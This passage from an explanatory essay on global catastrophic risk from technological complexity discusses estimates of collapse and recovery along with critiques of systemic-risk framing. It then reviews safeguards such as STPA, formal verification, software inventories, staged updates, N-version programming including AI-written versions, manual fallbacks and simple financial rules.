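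Ord has noticed the effect of this on his own colleagues. He told 80,000 Hours that people concerned about existential risk admire someone who works on asteroids, but may not see someone who tries to reduce tension between China and America as one of their own. He thinks the second person may be working on the larger risk.

Researchers can also revise their estimates of a specific hazard as evidence arrives. In a 2024 update to his book, Ord distinguishes two reasons to worry less about climate change. People have cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also learned that temperatures probably respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, so the risk was always lower than it seemed. That distinction would be much harder to make for the world's overall fragility.

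Humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. If these hazards had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million, so the true risk must be far lower. The same argument cannot be made for complexity, because people have depended on electricity for little more than a century.

Institutions favour the familiar hazards as well. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department to study what happens after an apocalypse, and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which they may not exist. But Ord rates the risk from unforeseen dangers about 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. The commentary on his estimates concludes that people who accept this ranking should perhaps put more effort into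 broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, which could help against dangers that nobody has identified.

### Can anyone test a systemic account?

A critic who prefers to study hazards can reply that systemic accounts can explain any crisis afterwards but predict little. After a crisis, a systemic researcher can easily find a slow stress, a trigger and a link along which the trouble spread. If no crisis happens, the researcher can say that the stress is still building. Arnscheidt and colleagues themselves note that warning signs of tipping points have often worked better for explaining past shifts than for predicting new ones.

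Systemic accounts also don't rank the causes. A funder who learns that trade, software and diplomacy all interact still has to decide which to spend money on. Lawyers have a similar complaint about the European Union's rules for AI and online platforms, which require companies to assess "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that critics find the term vague and hard to measure, and that different disciplines can legitimately model the same risk in incompatible ways.

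Hacker and colleagues respond with four criteria. A systemic risk is large in scale, does collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, may be irreversible, and spreads in ways nobody can fully predict. They also distinguish several ways AI could create such a risk, such as hundreds of applications sharing one model, or AI being built into government or finance. This makes the concept clearer, and researchers could at least count how many hospitals use the same model. But the criteria don't show how likely a disaster is.

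Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that their framework isn't a complete causal model, and that talk of "the global system" can hide who is responsible for a danger. They respond to the demand for a ranking mainly by arguing that nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes, let alone how likely each is. A list of hazards looks precise partly because it omits the interactions that nobody has worked out.

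The history of nuclear weapons supports the view that rankings of risk can miss important mechanisms. People had feared since 1945 that a nuclear war might end the world, but scientists identified nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, only in the early 1980s, partly by studying dust storms on Mars. Anyone who ranked the dangers of nuclear war in 1970 by the known mechanisms would have left out what may be the worst one. Ord draws a similar lesson for climate change, where most of his estimate of existential risk is for mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

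This is a good reason to study how systems affect each other, but not to assume that the unknown interactions are mostly bad. Some will help, as when a country with a failed harvest can buy grain from abroad. Systemic researchers could answer the critics better by making predictions, for example about which food importers would run short if two exporters had poor harvests in the same year.

### A long loss of electricity

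A prolonged loss of electricity and computer control across several continents is probably the clearest test of how much harm dependence on technology could do. A solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions or a cyberattack might cause one.

Water would be an early problem, because most cities need electricity to pump and treat it. Storage tanks and gravity would keep some taps running for a while, but treatment plants need fuel for their generators, and filling stations need electricity to pump that fuel. In 2011, the German parliament's technology assessment office studied a blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. It concluded that within days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential goods and services, and that medical care would largely break down after about a week. Help could still come from elsewhere in that scenario.

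Medicine would fail some patients sooner than others. People with kidney failure typically need dialysis several times a week. People with type 1 diabetes could live until their insulin ran out or spoiled, and replacing it would require a working factory and refrigerated transport. Months later, someone might die of a treatable infection because nobody was making antibiotics.

Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the effect on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Their statistical model relates yields to inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery:

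| Period | Assumption | Fall in yield, depending on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Farmers ration their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel | 15–37% |
| Later years | These stocks have run out | 35–48% |

Some regions that farm intensively could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

These losses would be disastrous, but half of humanity wouldn't necessarily starve. Farm animals eat roughly a third of the calories in the world's crops, so people could make up much of the shortfall by eating the grain themselves. But they would have to get it from the fields to the cities without normal transport or communications, a problem that an estimate of yields doesn't cover.

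A much more alarming figure is that 90 percent of Americans could die within a year of losing the grid. It comes from a 2008 congressional hearing, where a member of Congress described a novel with that outcome. William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic attacks, replied that the number was in the right range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population at the time. His estimate relies on a rough historical comparison rather than a model of a blackout, and it assumes that people wouldn't restore much of the grid or receive much help. Even if it were right, the 270 million deaths would be about a third of the 800 million that Arnscheidt and colleagues use as an approximate threshold, so the failure would have to extend well beyond one country to reach it.

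Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers a worldwide failure of food, water and power systems lasting more than six months. In her mildest case, a catastrophe has killed half of humanity but left buildings, roads and the climate intact. Even then, she doubts that all the systems would fail everywhere. If they did, she expects food stocks and other leftover goods to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, after which several tens of millions would live by farming, hunting and gathering.

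She considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case, but her account gives little reassurance about lesser catastrophes. If the initial four billion survivors dwindled to 40 million, 99 percent would have died or not been replaced. Her estimate is also a first attempt, as she spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving without these systems and relied mainly on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts.

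### Would the survivors recover?

Rodriguez's optimism about extinction depends mostly on how many separate groups would survive. If there are *n* groups and each has the same independent chance *q* of dying out, then

P(extinction) = q^n

Suppose only eight million people are left, a thousandth of humanity, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45 percent. But Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be almost certain to die out.

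She acknowledges that the groups' fates may not be independent. If there were a 10 percent chance of something that killed every group, such as a new disease or a worldwide crop failure, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent however many groups there were. But scattered groups without air travel would share fewer dangers than people do now, so the collapse would remove some of the links that had made the world fragile.

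Some survivors would also know how to farm. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest kept their land and tools, that would leave 50 to 100 million people who knew how to feed themselves. City dwellers might do much worse. She mentions the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

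Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. A group of 100 to 1,000 could be large enough to avoid severe inbreeding, but Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that effective cooperation may require far more people.

Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. Robert Wiblin suggested to Ord that a world limited to a billion people might have too few researchers and factories to make microprocessors, and could be unable to develop further. Ord replied that the world once had a billion people and kept developing, and that survivors would already know how many technologies work. He agreed that the argument holds for a small enough population, since ten people couldn't build a spacecraft however long they had.

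Rodriguez tried to put numbers on recovery in a separate draft. She guessed that an agricultural society would need about 10,000 years to industrialise if history ran again, or 90,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Survivors would have books, engines and scrap metal to learn from, which she thought would make them 3 to 90 times faster. That gave a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000. She then took the annual chance of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000, because the genus *Homo* had survived for a long time:

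P(recovery) ≈ (1 − 1/870,000)^years

This gives 99.99 percent for 100 years and about 96 percent for 33,000 years, close to her published range of 97 to 99.99 percent. But the formula assumes that people will eventually recover unless a natural catastrophe wipes them out first, which is the point in dispute. Rodriguez now calls the draft outdated and thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

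Grey and Segerie's review cites her work on extinction for the broader claim that humanity is extremely unlikely to suffer a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers. Her work gives this claim limited support, because the 2020 post covers only extinction within about a generation and leaves stagnation for later.

Depleted resources are a common reason to doubt that survivors of a collapse could industrialize again. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the industrial revolution may have reinforced itself, as coal powered the machines that helped people obtain more energy. People have since used up most of the easily accessible fossil fuels, so survivors might not be able to restart that cycle. Metals, however, would be easier to get than the first time, because survivors could take them from ruined cities.

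Civilisation might also collapse more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recovery has a 95 percent chance. Humanity then has a 77 percent chance of recovering from five collapses in a row. If each collapse uses up more resources and lowers the chance of the next recovery by five percentage points, the figure drops to 44 percent. Someone can therefore be optimistic about one recovery and still worry about the long run.

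A rebuilt civilisation could also have worse values. Its people might recover all the lost machines and use them to run a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition because it includes inescapable dystopias. Nobody has good evidence about which values would survive a collapse, and the new society could instead be kinder than ours.

### Causing a catastrophe or weakening the response

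Complexity by itself could cause an existential catastrophe only if a technical failure led to a worldwide collapse and the survivors then died out or never recovered. Suppose such a collapse has a 1 percent chance of happening in a century and the survivors have a 96 percent chance of recovering. The probability that complexity causes an existential catastrophe in that century would then be 0.04 percent, or 0.5 percent if the survivors had only an even chance of recovering.

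Complexity can contribute in fewer steps by weakening the response to another disaster. Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics could, for example, combine a 1 in 5 chance of a potentially catastrophic outbreak with a 1 in 6 chance that the response fails. If simpler backups for hospitals, power and food supplies lowered the chance of failure to 1 in 8, the pandemic risk would fall from 3.3 to 2.5 percent. That reduction of 0.8 percentage points is about twenty times the 0.04 percent in the optimistic case above, even though no complex system started the outbreak.

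But a society that simplified by giving up vaccines and genetic tests could easily be worse at stopping a pandemic.

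## What makes complex technology safer to depend on?

A hospital can become safer to depend on without giving up its vaccines and genetic tests, for example by learning to run for a day using paper instead of computers. A remedy like this is useful if it reveals faults earlier, limits their spread or speeds up repair. Its value also depends on how good the evidence for it is and how much complexity it adds.

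### Working backwards from the loss

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't drive off them. A rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, which is what every car on a ferry does. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the story to show that a system can fail even when every part works as designed, so an engineer who asked how each part might break wouldn't have found the problem.

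The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from what must not happen. Its main example is an airliner's automatic brakes:

1. **Loss:** People are dead or injured.
2. **Hazard:** The aircraft slows down during take-off after passing the speed at which it can still stop safely on the runway.
3. **Unsafe control action:** The automatic system applies the brakes during a normal take-off.
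4. **Constraint:** The automatic system must not apply the brakes during a normal take-off.

The analysts then look for reasons the system might break the constraint. For instance, a faulty sensor might indicate that the aircraft has just landed. They examine every command in this way, asking what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.

In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, Google's engineers describe a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that wasn't using its full share. In 2021 the program received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service, and scheduled a cut. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene, but this slack was useless because nobody was warned about the problem. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

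Google says STPA has since found hundreds of dangerous scenarios in its systems, and that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks. Leveson and Thomas claim it found everything older methods did, and more, in every comparison. Both claims come from people who promote the method, and neither shows how many accidents it prevented. Analysts using STPA consider the worst case, so they don't estimate which scenarios are likely. Its diagrams also tend to leave out physical distance, so analysts could overlook that two backup cables run in the same trench. But an analysis on paper adds no parts to a system, and a few weeks' work is a small effort if a failure could kill hundreds of people.

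### What a proof leaves out

Tests show only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification on every input. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for the language C by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues. Their proof, which another program checked, shows roughly that if the rules of C give a program a definite meaning, the machine code CompCert produces from it will behave accordingly.

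Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah compared CompCert with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including early versions of CompCert, translated some valid programs wrongly without a warning. But CompCert's errors were outside the part its proof covered. The team then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and found no wrong translations.

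One of the early errors got past a valid proof because the proof's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of numbers in instructions. CompCert produced an instruction with a number over that limit, and the next tool in the chain rejected it. A proof of this kind also assumes that the hardware works and that the proof checker is sound. It covers the program's results but not how long they take, so it wouldn't rule out an attack like Spectre. It also doesn't catch mistakes in the original program, so CompCert would have faithfully translated the software that crashed Mars Polar Lander.

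This is still unusually strong evidence for a safety measure. CompCert had taken about three person-years of work by 2009, and the programs it compiled ran somewhat slower than those from the best ordinary compilers. Most of its 42,000 lines were proof, which never runs on a user's machine and so can't crash it. But compilers suit the method well because the rules of C already define a correct result, and nobody has written equally precise rules for a system like hospital booking.

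### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. When someone finds a flaw in one component, its users can search their inventories instead of examining every machine. This would mainly speed up repair. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the software flaw Log4Shell, including time spent fixing affected systems as well as finding them.

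From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) will require manufacturers of most products with software to keep such an inventory and to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

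The inventory has to cover at least the top-level components, which are those the manufacturer included directly, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. Most packages affected by Log4Shell had inherited Log4j through other components, so an inventory that met only this minimum would usually have omitted it. Even a complete software inventory wouldn't show that two suppliers rent the same data centre. Inventories add little complexity, but they don't reveal new faults, and there is little direct evidence yet of how much harm they prevent.

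### Boundaries and staged updates

Once a fault is active, the damage depends largely on how far it can spread. Helbing recommends building systems from modules that can make some decisions locally, so that a broken link to the centre doesn't stop everything. For example, a water company could let its staff in each town run the local pumps, if they had the necessary training and information.

Modularity can make a system less efficient. Leveson and colleagues warn that loosely coupled designs often have this problem and may then fail to do their job acceptably. Dulac and colleagues, three of the same four researchers, say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Both can be true. For example, two small warehouses can supply the same shops as one large one but need more staff.

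Boundaries also protect only against the faults they block. Keeping computers far apart doesn't protect a service if they all rely on the same faulty software. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that a bug in YouTube's caching system interrupted its videos worldwide for fifteen minutes in 2016.

Updates can cross boundaries too, because every machine is set up to accept them. Companies can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and waiting before updating the rest. CrowdStrike has done this since 2024, when its faulty update crashed 8.5 million machines. If it had sent that update to 1 percent of them first and stopped the release when those machines crashed, only about 85,000 would have gone down.

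That file crashed machines at once, which is the kind of fault staging catches best. If a fault crashes only one machine in 100,000, there is a 43 percent chance that none of the first 85,000 will crash. A fault that isn't triggered for months will probably get through as well. Staging also leaves most machines without a security fix for longer, which is dangerous if attackers already know about the flaw. It takes little effort and limits sudden failures, but its users have to weigh the risk of a faulty update against the risk of a delayed fix.

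### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Machines would be less likely to fail together if they ran different software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write their own version of a program, and the system uses the answer most of the versions give. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

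Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

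Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight failed together. The published failure rates imply that, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input only about 126 times.

The programmers had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts. For example, several checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

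Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students' programs were more reliable than those in the critics' published experiments, and that a NASA study of 20 programs had reached the same conclusion about independence. A 1990 paper by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson added that minor differences in how people develop software probably wouldn't prevent many of these shared failures.

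Voting still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million, over 600 times lower than for one. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

### Can AI write more independent versions?

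The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that language models have made it much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests.

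Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of all possible groups never failed. But the reduction was only threefold, compared with seventeenfold for the students' programs. A group of three can fail only on an input where at least two programs fail, so the average group's 131 failures all fell among those 429 inputs. For the average to be that high, large numbers of the 48 programs must often have failed together. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

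Writing redundant programs with different models seems to help more than writing them in different languages. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from the same model.

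These gains may be worthwhile for ordinary software, but they don't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could establish independence at that level of reliability. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, testing it on a single computer would take over 100,000 years, on average, to produce one failure.

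Using diverse programs to detect errors is safer than relying on a majority vote to correct them. Swedish railways ran two different programs to control their signals, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. This works only if stopping is safe, which it is for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. It also fails if both programs make the same mistake.

### Fallbacks and practice

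Dulac and colleagues point out that providing lifeboats doesn't require predicting every way a ship could sink. Fallbacks in general don't require predicting every failure, which makes them especially useful against faults that stay hidden until they cause damage.

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to more than 230,000 people. Workers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Kim Zetter, Wired, 2016) reports that the outages lasted only one to six hours, although the control centres still weren't fully working more than two months later. Zetter adds that many American control systems have no manual backup.

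A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company found that none of its five backup or replication methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer had made a copy about six hours earlier for another purpose. Trying to restore one file each month would probably have exposed the problem.

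Grid operators practise too. North American rules require them to test each power station in their restart plans at least once every three years, to check that it can start without outside power. Operators can't shut down a continent's grid to rehearse the whole restart, so they practise the rest in simulations. Google's engineers rehearse outages in a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune.

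People also have to keep the skills that a fallback requires. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it, and brought it back in 2015, partly because of the threat of cyberattacks. Teaching a skill for a few hours each year takes much less effort than relearning it in an emergency. But a fallback adds equipment and procedures, and people who use it once a year will make more mistakes than people who use it every day.

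### The dog and the frisbee

Simpler rules might reduce the need for some of these safeguards. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech he wrote with Vasileios Madouros, that financial regulation had become too complex. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, without calculating the frisbee's path. International rules on how much capital banks need, by contrast, had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 pages in their third version.

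The complex rules weight each of a bank's assets by its estimated risk, while a simple leverage ratio divides the bank's capital by its total assets, unweighted. Haldane compared the two measures at about 100 large banks, using figures from before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio helped distinguish banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio didn't do so to a statistically significant degree.

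Complex rules need a lot of data. A formula with thousands of estimated risks can fit the accidents of the past ten years and still predict the next ten badly. Serious crises are rare, so regulators have little data to correct it with.

The leverage ratio ignores how risky a bank's assets are. A bank with £4 of capital and £100 of assets has a ratio of 4 percent whether it holds safe government bonds or risky loans. If the ratio were the only rule, banks would have a reason to choose the loans, which pay more. The ratio may also have predicted failure well partly because few regulators were using it, so most banks had little reason to manipulate it. Haldane's evidence comes mainly from one crisis, and it supports using a simple rule as a check on the complex one, as current international rules do, more than it supports relying on the simple rule alone.

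Making a machine simpler can also make it less safe. Airliners carry a device that warns pilots when another aircraft is too close. Removing it would make the aircraft simpler but flying more dangerous. Simplifying helps most when designers can remove something people don't need.

### Who pays?

The CrowdStrike failure illustrates Manheim's point that companies underinvest in resilience because others bear much of the loss. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost large American companies $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue for the year, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the loss.

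Even a good remedy can burden people in ways that seem unfair. With staged updates, the owners of the first machines take a risk that protects everyone else, so a company should probably choose owners who agree to go first and avoid starting with hospitals. Software inventories cost manufacturers money but mainly help their customers. They can also create work for the volunteers who maintain a free component, if those customers send them thousands of questions.

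Helbing proposes using sensor networks to measure how people and companies affect others, and charging or rewarding them accordingly. This might work for traffic jams, where sensors can count the cars, but for missing backups it would face the same difficulty as a tax on fragility.

Regulators can more easily require specific precautions than a set reduction in risk, because an inspector can check that a hospital has practised working on paper this year without calculating how much risk the exercise removed. The Cyber Resilience Act follows this approach and allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. Manufacturers will probably pass some of the cost of complying on to their customers, who also get most of the benefit.

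Such rules could still increase fragility in one respect. A company with five employees may need almost as much paperwork for a product as a company with 50,000. If small suppliers stop selling, more customers will depend on the few large ones that remain.
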